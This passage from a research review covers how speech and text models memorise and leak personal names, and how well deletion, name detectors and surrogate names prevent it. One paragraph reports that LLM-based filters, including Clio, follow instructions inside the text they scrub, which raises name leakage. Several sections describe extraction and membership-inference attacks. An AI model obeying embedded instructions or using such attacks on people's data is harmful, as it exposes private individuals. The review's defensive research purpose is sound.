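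Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of each name, which may be enough for a model to memorise it. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) describes tests on the same kind of encoder, with 600 million parameters and a million steps of BEST-RQ pretraining on LibriLight. The tests followed Wang and colleagues' method of planting recordings of random words in the fine-tuning data. Recordings that appeared only once had an average exposure of 4.8, compared with about 1 for a typical unmemorised recording. With gradient clipping, exposure stayed at the minimum for recordings that appeared fewer than four times. Random words are unusually distinctive, so a surname in an ordinary sentence may be harder to memorise from a single recording.

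*Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the first use of differential privacy in pretraining a speech encoder on audio alone, again with BEST-RQ. The guarantee covers only pretraining because the fine-tuning data is assumed to be public.

### Memorisation in newer speech models

Many newer speech systems connect an audio encoder to a large language model, which writes the transcript or answers questions about a recording. In these systems, a name can also come from the language model's own training text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found LibriSpeech test sentences in text collections used to train language models. Speech recognisers built on a language model trained on the test sentences had only slightly different error rates, but they assigned those sentences much higher probabilities. Cleaning the audio would not remove a name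 that the language model had learned from text, so a developer would have to clean both the audio and the text.

*Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models* (Liu, 2025) presents the first measurements of memorisation in LLM-based speech recognisers and a way to make a trained model forget selected data. The closest thing to a new removal test is a later experiment in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026). Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with about 7 billion parameters that accepts speech, on 2,000 spoken questions about some 800 invented people. Half of the questions were about private details such as phone numbers and salaries, and the rest were about harmless facts such as hobbies.

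After 40 passes through the data, the model answered 49.4% of the private questions correctly. A model fine-tuned only on the harmless questions got 0.7% of the private questions right and did slightly better on the harmless ones, with 70.4% correct compared with 65.3%. Trying to make the first model forget the private answers worked less well. The best method cut correct private answers to 9.7% with little other damage, but reducing them to 1.0% lowered accuracy on harmless questions to 37.0%.

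This supports removing sensitive data before training, but Liu didn't face the hard part of Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, which was finding the private examples in automatic transcripts. Liu already knew exactly which examples were private. The model also saw the data during fine-tuning, repeated far more often than a typical name is in pretraining. The second model had never seen the private answers, so its 0.7% success rate must come from lucky guesses or mistakes by the language model that graded the answers. Some of the 0.3% in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment could likewise be lucky guesses.

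Researchers disagree about how much a leak depends on the original speaker's voice. Dong and colleagues tested whether two audio language models responded differently to recordings from their training data than to unseen ones. On speeches from the European Parliament, their method for telling the two apart scored 62 for one model and 68 for the other, where 50 is chance. When a synthetic voice read the same words, the scores fell to about 50. They conclude that the models had memorised particular voices together with particular words, and that changing the voices before training would reduce the risk.

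Their evidence for this is weak. A classifier that used only acoustic features scored 67 on the same speeches, so the training and test recordings already sounded different. A synthetic voice removes that difference too, so the scores could have fallen even if the model had memorised nothing. Liu also found substantial leakage when the voices asking the questions were new to the model. Disguising the speakers therefore may not protect the people they mention. The same limit applies to methods that erase a speaker from a trained recogniser, such as the one in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), because other speakers may have said the same name.

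Fine-tuning on a name does not always produce a leak. Züfle and Niehues fine-tuned two speech models on recordings of particular words, then played them similar-sounding words. The models almost never wrote the fine-tuned word instead unless it was also in the prompt. But the audio in this test contained the spoken word, whereas noise masking removes it, so the model has to guess what is missing.

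People whose recordings got past a filter would have trouble finding out. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three audio language models on 640 recordings and tried to distinguish these from 645 others. Given only the recordings, their method scored at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached about 0.82 on the two models for which they also supplied the training questions and answers. A poor score from a recording alone is therefore not good evidence that the model retained nothing from it.

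As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the removal test on a speech model pretrained on untranscribed audio. The evidence that automatic transcripts are good enough for removing names still comes from one corpus of clearly read audiobooks and roughly 15 leaked names. Phone calls or medical consultations would be a harder test because people interrupt each other and speak unclearly.

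## Removing personal data from text and training again

Developers can search text for the exact words to remove, without relying on a transcript that may be wrong. This also makes removal easier to test. Researchers delete text from the training data, train a new model and check whether it still produces that text. The main experiments of this kind used passages and email addresses rather than names. Some of the new models still produced deleted text, and others produced addresses that the original model had not.

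### Near-copies of a deleted passage

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, pretrained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it wrote the next 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and repeated the test.

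The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages. The deletion had removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens, so slightly different versions remained. For example, one passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the corpus also contained quotations of it with different capitalization or a few words missing. Searching for near-copies takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues did it for only a few randomly chosen passages, but they found near-copies of every one.

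They also tried stricter filters, which moved a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted each window that shared a long enough run of tokens with any target passage.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of corpus kept | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

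The strictest filter deleted almost a third of the corpus, because many five-token phrases are common. Most of the text the model could still complete was predictable, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. One passage it could still complete was a list of US presidents with their dates in office. A filter that matches runs of five tokens cannot target a name as short as "James Madison", and the model had presumably learned the order of the presidents from other pages.

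Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model produced deleted text without a near-copy or an obvious pattern to work from. This is reassuring for private names, since a patient's surname can't be predicted from a pattern. The 40% figure probably also overstates how much personal information would survive, because the openings of web pages contain a lot of standard wording. Several surviving passages came from genealogy sites that use the same sentences for every surname. The prompt already contained the surname, so the model could copy it.

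In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the passages, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. This rate may be higher because a corpus about six times as large would contain more near-copies.

A model can even reconstruct a text from damaged copies. Liu and colleagues took short texts, including part of a news article, that were too recent to be in existing models' training data. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of each text, with different tokens replaced at random in each copy. Even when about half of the tokens in each copy were random, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the original texts exactly. If a detector misses different parts of a record in different copies, a model could therefore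 reconstruct the record from what remains. But reconstruction usually took hundreds of copies, so the danger is mainly to people whose records circulate widely.

### Deleting some addresses exposes others

Removing one person's data can also change what a model reveals about other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this with email addresses from Enron, a US energy company whose staff emails are public. They inserted each address exactly once into a set of Wikipedia articles. They then checked that GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, did not already reproduce the addresses, and fine-tuned it on the articles.

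To see what leaked, they gave the model 25,000 prompts, each ten tokens of random web text. The model wrote 256 tokens after each prompt, and they searched the output for addresses from the training data. An attacker could prompt the model the same way without knowing anything about the people involved.

Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model revealed, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL again on the remaining data and used the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the first one had not. They deleted those too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the prompts produced no further addresses.

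Researchers call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer exposes another. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) first described it in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. The researchers used an attack called membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training data, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the set, which let them rank every image by how reliably the attack gave the right answer for it.

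They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the other 45,000. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that a model had not trained on. Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5% of all training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, which was less than half the original overall rate but six times the earlier rate for the same images.

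Carlini and colleagues think this happens because a model memorises unusual images most strongly, so when the most unusual ones are removed, others stand out in their place. They ruled out several other explanations. Measurement error was tiny, since two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicate images.

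The finding matters for deletion requests because people whose data has leaked are the most likely to ask for its removal, and granting their requests may expose the data of others who did not ask.

### How strong the evidence is for text

The evidence from email addresses is weaker than the evidence from images. Borkar and colleagues tested whether the new addresses could have appeared by chance, since training the same model twice can give slightly different results. They fine-tuned five more models on the unchanged data, with the same starting weights and data order. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five models did.

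That rules out small variations in the computer's arithmetic, but the deletions may have exposed new addresses simply by shifting the text. Borkar and colleagues joined the articles together and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens, so deleting an address presumably moved everything after it and changed many of the blocks. Shuffling the data without deleting anything might have exposed different addresses too. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, as one would expect if any disturbance to the data has this effect. Replacing each deleted address with ordinary text of the same length would have been a better test.

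Borkar and colleagues propose that the newly exposed addresses were already close to the threshold of memorisation. They support this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Low perplexity means the model gives the text a high probability. The addresses that emerged only in later rounds had low perplexity under the original model, much like those it produced from the start. Addresses that no model produced had higher perplexity.

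If that is right, a better attack might have found many of the "new" addresses in the original model. The deletion experiment generated text using only the most likely next token, and Borkar and colleagues found that this reveals far fewer addresses than sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. Deletion may therefore have changed which addresses these prompts uncovered more than it changed what the model had memorised, in which case the people concerned would have been at risk from the start. For the same reason, finding no leaks after four rounds does not mean the final model was safe, as Borkar and colleagues acknowledge.

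### Fewer addresses, less leakage

In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues varied how many addresses the data contained. They made ten datasets, the first with 10% of the addresses and each later one adding another 10%, and fine-tuned a separate model on each for three passes. When they sampled each token from the 40 most likely, the model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283.

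Twice as many addresses therefore produced about five times as many leaks. Part of the increase came from people whose addresses were in the data all along. Of the addresses in the smallest dataset, the model trained on the full set revealed about 7.5 times as many as the model trained on the smallest dataset alone. Borkar and colleagues compared every pair of models on the addresses in both models' training data, and the model trained on more addresses revealed more of them in 41 of 45 comparisons. They calculate that chance would produce such a result less than one time in 100 million. The trend is clear, but that figure overstates the certainty because the 45 comparisons reuse the same ten models and so are not independent.

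A likely reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, even after unrelated text, and some of them are real. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with the invented biographies in Hubble. Models trained on some of the biographies gave a higher probability even to biographies that weren't in their training data, apparently because they had learned the format.

Each of the ten models started from the same original GPT-2-XL, so the experiment also shows what happens when a developer removes addresses. Removing a random half of them cut the number of leaks from 283 to 57. Partial removal can therefore reduce total leakage even though the onion effect can leave a few individuals more exposed.

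### Later training can expose an earlier name

Borkar and colleagues also found that a model may start to reveal an address long after last training on it. They saved and tested the model after every tenth of the data. Some addresses did not appear right after the model trained on them, but did after it trained on other, similar text. They call this assisted memorisation and found that it accounted for up to a third of memorised addresses and was less common in smaller models.

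When a model begins to reveal an email address from earlier training data, the trigger is often later text that shares part of the address. For example, a model that has trained on john.mccarthy@gmail.com without revealing it may begin to produce the address after training on text that mentions other people called John or McCarthy. To test this, Borkar and colleagues took 177 cases of assisted memorisation, removed text containing the names in each address from the later data and repeated that stage of training. In 167 cases, the model no longer revealed the address.

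However, many of those addresses might have stayed hidden after any change to the later data. Borkar and colleagues took four of them and repeated the later training seven times for each, using entirely fresh data. The address emerged in only 36% of the runs. At that rate, about 114 of the 177 would have stayed hidden without any targeted filter. This comparison is rough, because the test covered only four addresses and replaced all of the later data, but it suggests that overlapping names explain fewer than 167 of the cases.

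Other evidence does support the role of overlap. Borkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model to predict which of several addresses with the same first name the language model would later reveal. It had a precision of 94% and a recall of 87%, and its most useful input was the number of pairs of neighbouring tokens that the address shared with the later data. Overlapping text could also make the language model reveal addresses again after it had stopped revealing them.

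Borkar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can bring out personal information from pretraining, but their own experiment used fine-tuning for both the earlier and the later data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) comes closer to testing that claim. Its three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, had memorised Enron addresses well before the experiment. Further training rewarded them for correct answers to factual questions that contained no personal information, and afterwards the addresses were easier to extract. The models never produced any decoy addresses that they had not trained on, so the increase came from memorised data rather than guessing.

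The models' reasoning ability and their tendency to refuse requests changed little, so the usual pre-release checks would not reveal the problem. A developer who finds no leaked names in a newly pretrained model may find that it leaks them after fine-tuning. Names that a filter removed before pretraining cannot resurface this way unless the later data contains them.

### How often and when a missed name appears

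How much a missed name matters depends partly on how many times it remains in the corpus. Wei and colleagues varied this number in Hubble, using invented biographies that each gave a person's name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and an ID number. Some biographies never appeared in the corpus, which shows what complete removal would achieve. A model could sometimes still guess a detail about these people, such as nationality from the name.

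One of the most sensitive tests compares the probabilities a model gives to different biographies. The score is the chance that a biography from the training data gets a higher probability than one the model never saw, so 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. These are the scores for the models pretrained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the corpus | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
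|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the larger model, a filter that cut the copies of a biography from 64 to one would reduce detection from certain to little better than chance. The smaller model needed roughly four times as many copies to reach a similar score. These scores are averages, so a few biographies that appeared only once may have been easier to detect than the rest.

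Some strings may also be easier to memorise than others. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted strings of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and these left a stronger trace than strings of random tokens. Increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured risk. Rare surnames might be similarly easy to memorise, although tokenizers often split unfamiliar surnames into common tokens.

Sentences about a real person are usually worded differently, not copied exactly. To test the effect of this, Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that were reworded each time they appeared. When the questioner knew everything about a person except one fact, the larger model picked the right answer from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When the questioner had only the name, the larger model did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies,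 at least for biographies that appeared many times. Deduplication would not catch these paraphrases, so a developer estimating someone's risk should count every mention of the person.

Wei and colleagues found that a given number of missed mentions matters less in a larger corpus. Meta's commercial model Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble corpus. A name that appears only a handful of times in that much text is probably hard to extract, but the largest models also have many more parameters than Hubble's, which raises the risk.

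The timing of the mentions matters too. Hubble models forgot biographies that appeared only early in training, and Wei and colleagues also found that a model trained on the planted text only in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on it throughout. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found considerable forgetting when they planted answers to test questions. Answers that appeared four times raised the finished model's score on those questions by only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for answers that appeared 144 times.

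Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training. A developer could do this with sources where a filter is likely to miss names, such as scraped forums. But the team did not test whether the forgotten biographies came back after fine-tuning, and the experiments with Enron addresses suggest that some might. Early placement is a sensible extra precaution for data that a filter has already cleaned.

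### What carries over to names in pretraining

The numbers from the Enron experiments are weak evidence of how many names would leak from a pretrained model. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned on a small collection of articles, so a single address made up a far larger share of the data than it would in a pretraining corpus. The results from Hubble suggest that this share affects leakage.

The ripple effects may carry over, but probably only between similar kinds of text. In Hubble, models memorised the biographies about equally well whether or not the corpus also contained planted book passages and test questions. Wei and colleagues did not vary the number of other biographies, which would be a closer parallel to adding or removing addresses.

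Names are also harder to study than email addresses. An email address is usually unique, so a model that reproduces a complete one from its training data has identified someone. A common name by itself reveals almost nothing, so a test for leaked names has to check whether the model connects the name to something private, such as an illness.

A name also takes more forms than an address. Someone called John McCarthy may appear as "J. McCarthy", under a misspelling or inside an email address. A filter that catches only the full name leaves these variants in the text. They are much like the near-copies that allowed models to complete deleted passages.

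The most important difference between the onion experiments and filtering before pretraining is what gets removed. In the experiments, researchers removed only the most exposed items and left thousands of similar ones in the data. A company that deletes names one at a time as people complain would likewise leave similar names in the data. A filter that runs before pretraining targets every name, including those that would become exposed once others were removed. It also removes much of the overlapping text that can trigger assisted memorisation.

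The smallest of the ten Enron datasets is the best available stand-in for such a filter. It contained a random 10% of the addresses, as if a detector with 90% recall had removed the rest. The full set produced 283 leaks, so a random tenth of the addresses should account for about 28 of them. Addresses in the smallest set were roughly 7.5 times less likely to leak, which would reduce those 28 leaks to about four. On this rough estimate, a filter that misses one address in ten would prevent almost 99% of the leaks.

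A real filter would probably do worse, because it tends to miss unusual names rather than random ones. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual images were the most exposed, and the same may be true of unusual names. In the speech experiment, researchers used a realistic filter to remove names from audiobooks, but there were too few leaked names to settle the question.

A better test would be to add invented people with common and rare names to a pretraining corpus, then filter it with an ordinary name detector. One model would be trained on the unfiltered corpus and another on the filtered version. Comparing the two models on the names the detector missed would show whether filtering makes those people safer or more exposed.

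## How well tools find names in text and transcripts

A filter protects only the people whose names it finds. Developers can choose from four kinds of detector, and many tools combine them.

Pattern rules search for text with a fixed shape, such as the @ sign and domain in an email address. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a perfect score for such rules on email addresses and 95.5% on bank card numbers. For names, a rule can at best look for a title, as the LibriLight filter did with "mister".

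A detector can also compare each word with a list of known names. Stanford's hospitals use names from their own records, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. A developer with billions of scraped web pages has no comparable list of the people mentioned in them. Lists also miss nicknames and misspellings.

Name taggers learn from text in which people have marked the names, then label every word in new text, taking the surrounding words into account. *RedactionBench* (2026) explains the usual labels with "Hi, I'm John Doe". Taggers label "John" as the beginning of a person's name, "Doe" as the inside of one, and the other words as outside. Cohn, Laish and colleagues (2019), in *Audio De-identification*, built a typical tagger of its time. It turned each word into numbers that reflected its usual meaning and its spelling, read the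 text in both directions and chose the most probable sequence of labels. Popular taggers today include spaCy and Flair, and Microsoft's Presidio combines spaCy with pattern rules.

The newest detectors are large language models (LLMs). The developer gives the model a passage and asks it to list the names. An LLM doesn't need training text with the names already marked, and it can draw on broad knowledge of the world, but it costs far more to run than a tagger.

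Names are difficult for all four. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) point out that many names are also words, places or dates, such as Brown, Jordan and May. Some cultures put the family name first or leave it out. The same man may be William in one document and Bill in another, and a name from another script can have several English spellings, such as Yusuf and Youssef.

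### Recall and precision on names

A tool's score can vary widely between benchmarks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), spaCy found 96.7% of people's names in one set of texts and 95.1% in a less familiar set. Presidio's figures were identical, presumably because it relies on spaCy for names. A Qwen LLM had the best overall F1 score for personal information but found only 73.3% of the names in the first set and 77.7% in the second.

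*PIIBench* (2026) gives both spaCy and Presidio an F1 score of only about 0.26 on names. F1 penalises false alarms as well as missed names, and the benchmark gives credit only when a tool marks exactly the right words and assigns the right type. Presidio scored just 0.13 on email addresses, even though a simple rule should find most of them, so mismatched labels probably explain much of the low score on names as well.

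A privacy filter needs a more lenient measure. *PRvL* (2025) includes one that gives full credit when a tool masks the right words under the wrong label. For example, a filter that mistakes a person named "Jordan" for the country still removes the name.

Newer tools still miss a lot of personal information. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compares detectors on legal and medical text across all types of personal information. OpenAI Privacy Filter, a recent detector, found 64% to 67% of the items, but only about a quarter of what it marked was correct. GLiNER2-PII itself found 72% in legal text and 68% in medical text. A bigger model isn't always better at finding names. In the *GLiNER Guard* comparison, a tagger with 184 million parameters, trained for the task, detected names better than all the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

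LLMs have an advantage when someone gives only part of an identifier or disguises it. *REDACT* (2026) reports that, across all types of personal information, Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones, and that LLMs handled partial mentions more reliably. A developer who wants to catch "J. McC." as well as "John McCarthy" may therefore need both kinds of tool.

Recall per mention also makes a filter look safer than recall per document does, because a single miss can identify someone. *RedactOR* (2025) counts a record as a success only if the tool finds every item. On this measure, three systems for medical records scored between 80% and 87% for people's names.

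*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024) examines the names that a tagger missed in reports of drug side effects. Of 71 reports that contained names, 13 still had at least part of a name after filtering. The tagger missed short names and initials more often than longer names. Experts who reviewed the 13 reports judged that one leak identified a person directly, two could do so indirectly, and the other ten would not have identified anyone. A count of missed names can therefore overstate the harm.

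Misses can also cluster on one kind of name. *ClinFly* (2025) describes a tool that removed 443 of 449 identifying items from 50 medical reports, a recall of 99%. Three of its six misses were the maiden name of a patient's mother.

### Ambiguous names and unequal protection

Pham and colleagues tested detectors on names that are easy to mistake for something else. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five short passages that would make sense whether the name meant a person or a thing, such as one about finding traces of Adomite at a work site. For comparison, they used 200 of the most popular American first names of the past century. The table gives recall for some of the detectors.

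| Detector | Popular US names | All ambiguous names | Names like minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 87% | 60% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 41% |
| PrivateAI | 99.5% | 72% | 18% |

The small Llama model did well on ambiguous names partly because it over-reported. About 4.5% of the names it listed were wrong, compared with at most 0.2% for the larger LLMs. Pham and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.0, which found 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names and listed no false ones, so part of the weakness may already be gone.

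These figures do not show how often detectors miss names in ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose confusing names and passages. They showed 204 volunteers some of the names that LLMs often got wrong, and the volunteers recognised only 66% as people. If a person mistakes a surname for a company, a filter that removes company names would still delete it, but the LLMs often left the mineral-like names out of their answers entirely.

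LLM detectors may also follow instructions in the text they are checking, a weakness that taggers lack. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, an Anthropic system that uses the company's Claude models to summarise users' conversations without names. They gave it invented conversations in which a user asked for help rewording a passage. Ambiguous names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries, rising to 18.2% when the user also asked the assistant to keep the name intact. Popular names leaked at about 7.6% either way, mostly because some, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places. A developer who uses an LLM to clean chat logs before training would encounter many such requests.

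Detectors may also protect some groups less well than others. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research that found noticeable demographic bias in many open-source and commercial name detectors, but they did not compare recall by name origin or gender. The ambiguous names they tested were all in the Latin alphabet, so the results don't cover names in Arabic or Chinese script.

They did find that detectors recognised more common names better in some categories, such as names that resemble organisations. In others, such as names that resemble minerals, recall fell again for the most common names. A name that is common in Brazil may be rare in the mostly English text that many detectors are trained on, so this pattern would tend to disadvantage people with such names. The only directly identifying leak in the side-effect reports was an Indian name, though a single case can't establish bias. Developers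 should therefore measure recall separately for each group whose names appear in their corpus.

### An early test on scrubbed text

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a text model still leaked after a tagger had cleaned its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million parameters, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one copy of the data, they used Flair and Presidio to find names, places, dates and 18 other kinds of information, and replaced each item with a mask.

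They then attacked the models in several ways. Without any defence, sampling text from the model recovered 23% of the personal information in its training data. Given a sentence with one item missing, they filled in the right item 18% of the time, and picked it from 100 candidates 70% of the time. Scrubbing cut the first two rates to zero and the third to 1%, the same as guessing.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to clean the data and to count the leaks. If both taggers missed an unusual surname, it stayed in the training data, and if the model later wrote it, the taggers would probably fail to count the leak. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound. They base their conclusion that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks on the known error rates of taggers, including a recall of 97% for names in one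 set of clinical records, rather than on any name they recovered from the scrubbed model.

Scrubbing did not hide which sentences the model had trained on. An attack for telling training sentences from unseen ones scored 0.96 on the undefended model and 0.82 on the scrubbed one, where 0.5 is chance. Someone who already knew the details of a case could therefore often tell that it was in the training data, even with the names removed. Differential privacy lowered the score to 0.5 but still leaked about 3% of the personal information, so the two defences protected against different risks.

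### From a recording to a silenced name

For speech, the detector works on a transcript that may already contain mistakes. A typical system transcribes the recording with start and end times for each word, runs a name tagger on the transcript, then silences the matching parts of the audio. *EgoEMS* (2025), which presents a dataset of recordings from emergency medical care, used spaCy this way and replaced the names with beeps or silence.

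Speech recognition makes somewhat more mistakes on names than on other words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports 13 comparisons on dictated English messages that mention people, products and apps. In all 13, the software transcribed names correctly less often than other words, by up to 9.7 percentage points. Only the largest gap remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and no gap was significant on quiet recordings alone.

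Speech recognition still has high error rates on names and technical terms in lectures, according to Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025) in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*. They had an LLM correct the transcripts using the sound of the words and the topic of the lecture, which removed up to 30% of those errors. A filter can still catch a misspelled name, so not every such error lets a name through.

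Cohn and colleagues tested the whole process on recorded telephone conversations in which they had marked names, ages, places and other identifying details. Google's speech recognition at the time had a word error rate of 41.8% on the identifying words and 38.3% on the rest. Both rates are high, and current software would probably do much better.

Their tagger had a recall of 88% and a precision of 92% on transcripts that people had typed. *Named Entity Recognition for Audio De-Identification* (2022) quotes these figures as if they described the whole system, but on the real audio the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.90 to 0.51. That score comes from a lenient version of the test, in which silencing less than half of a word was enough. In a sample of missed words, the tagger caused 50% of the misses and the speech recognition caused 45%. Most of the rest were words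 that the system had found but silenced at slightly the wrong moment.

The training data mattered a great deal. A tagger trained on written medical notes found only 37% of the identifying words in the typed telephone transcripts. One trained on typed transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients found 18%, even though that data also came from speech. Adding error-containing machine transcripts to the training data made almost no difference on typed transcripts, but it raised the F1 score for the whole chain from 0.46 to 0.51. A developer can't assume that a tagger with 95% recall on news articles will do nearly as well on helpline calls.

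More recent evidence from transcripts is better, though the task was different. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), researchers used an LLM to identify speakers' names from transcripts of public meetings and compared its answers with those of research assistants. The LLM had 84% recall and 78% precision for surnames. The transcripts often contained only part of a name or a phonetic misspelling, but people at public meetings tend to introduce themselves, which should make their names easier to find than names mentioned in passing.

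Checking the recording again can catch some of the names that the text filter misses. *RedactOR* added a second step that searched clinical audio for sensitive moments after the text filter had run. This step muted several names that the first had missed and raised all-or-nothing recall on direct identifiers by about 12%. Most of the extra sections it muted were only background noise, such as typing, so little speech was lost. Cohn and colleagues had earlier run their tagger on several alternative transcripts and silenced anything it marked in any of them, but this helped only slightly.

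### How the errors add up

Small error rates at each step can leave a large number of names in a big corpus. Take an invented example in which speech recognition writes 90% of spoken names correctly and the tagger finds 95% of those. If the tagger finds none of the misspelled names, the share of mentions caught is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or 85.5%. In a corpus with 10 million mentions of names, 1.45 million would remain. If errors are independent, the chance that the filter catches all five mentions of one person is

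$$0.855^5 \approx 0.46$$

so more than half of the people mentioned five times would still have their name somewhere in the data.

Errors at different steps are not independent. Cohn and colleagues multiplied the error rates of their separate components and expected a recall of about 44%, but one version of the system achieved 53%. This is probably because a tagger can recognise a misspelled name from the words around it, and because some names are hard for both components, but a mention that both get wrong counts as only one miss.

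Tools also tend to repeat their errors on the same name. A surname missing from a speech recogniser's training data is likely to be transcribed wrongly each time, often as a similar-sounding ordinary word. In the blurred-speech tests by Rajasekhar and colleagues, the model was much worse at recognising names and similar items that it had not trained on. A tagger can also miss the same surname repeatedly, though the result depends partly on context. Most of the detectors that Pham and colleagues examined were inconsistent on at least 10% of the ambiguous names, recognising a name in one passage and missing it in another.

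This changes who bears the risk. Suppose the 10 million mentions belong to 2 million people with five mentions each. If errors are independent, about 1.1 million people have at least one mention left, usually one or two, and only about 130 have all five left. If the filter instead catches either every mention of a person or none, 1.71 million people are completely protected and 290,000 have all five mentions left. The filter misses 1.45 million mentions in both cases, and real filters fall somewhere between them. The second case is probably worse for privacy because models memorise repeated text more readily, but developers who know only the average recall cannot tell which case their filter is closer to.

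### Hiding missed names among invented ones

Surrogates offer some protection for names that a filter misses, because a real name stands out less among invented names than among placeholders. Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organisation, gives the example of a note about "Mr. Jones", aged 64, who has come in with his son Doug. The filter made up the name Jones and the age but missed the son's real name, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that Doug is real.

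Researchers have tested whether people can spot the real names. Slides from the National Academies give the results of a 2013 pilot with about 130 cancer notes, in which the researchers deliberately weakened the filter so that it missed six patients' names. One reviewer made no guesses, and the other made 12 and found four of the six names. Six names are too few for a reliable estimate, but *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that human readers miss about 70% of the real information left among surrogates.

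Programs do much better and can expose about two-thirds of the leaked information, according to Osborne and colleagues. In a parrot attack, the attacker marks everything that looks like a name, real or invented, in part of the released text and trains a new tagger on it. The new tagger tends to make the same mistakes as the original filter. If it misses an obvious name in the remaining text, the original filter probably missed that name too, which suggests that the name is real.

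The way a filter assigns surrogates also affects how easy it is to spot a name it missed. Suppose a note mentions a patient called Sandy seven times and the filter misses one mention. If the filter always replaces Sandy with Sara, the note contains six Saras and one Sandy, so Sandy stands out. Osborne and colleagues therefore vary the surrogate. At each mention, their program has an even chance of keeping the previous surrogate or drawing a new one. The one remaining Sandy then no longer stands out, because the note might also contain Sara twice, Ann once and Maria three times.

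Osborne and colleagues simulated this on hospital notes, counting a leak whenever the real item appeared more often than the most repeated surrogate. With a filter that missed 0.1% of items, varying the surrogates cut the share of documents with a leak from 27.1% to 0.1%. But detectors miss far more than 0.1% of names. The team also cites a test with a real filter on 400 discharge summaries, in which its method leaked names at an average rate of 3.8%, compared with 13.1% when every mention got a new random surrogate.

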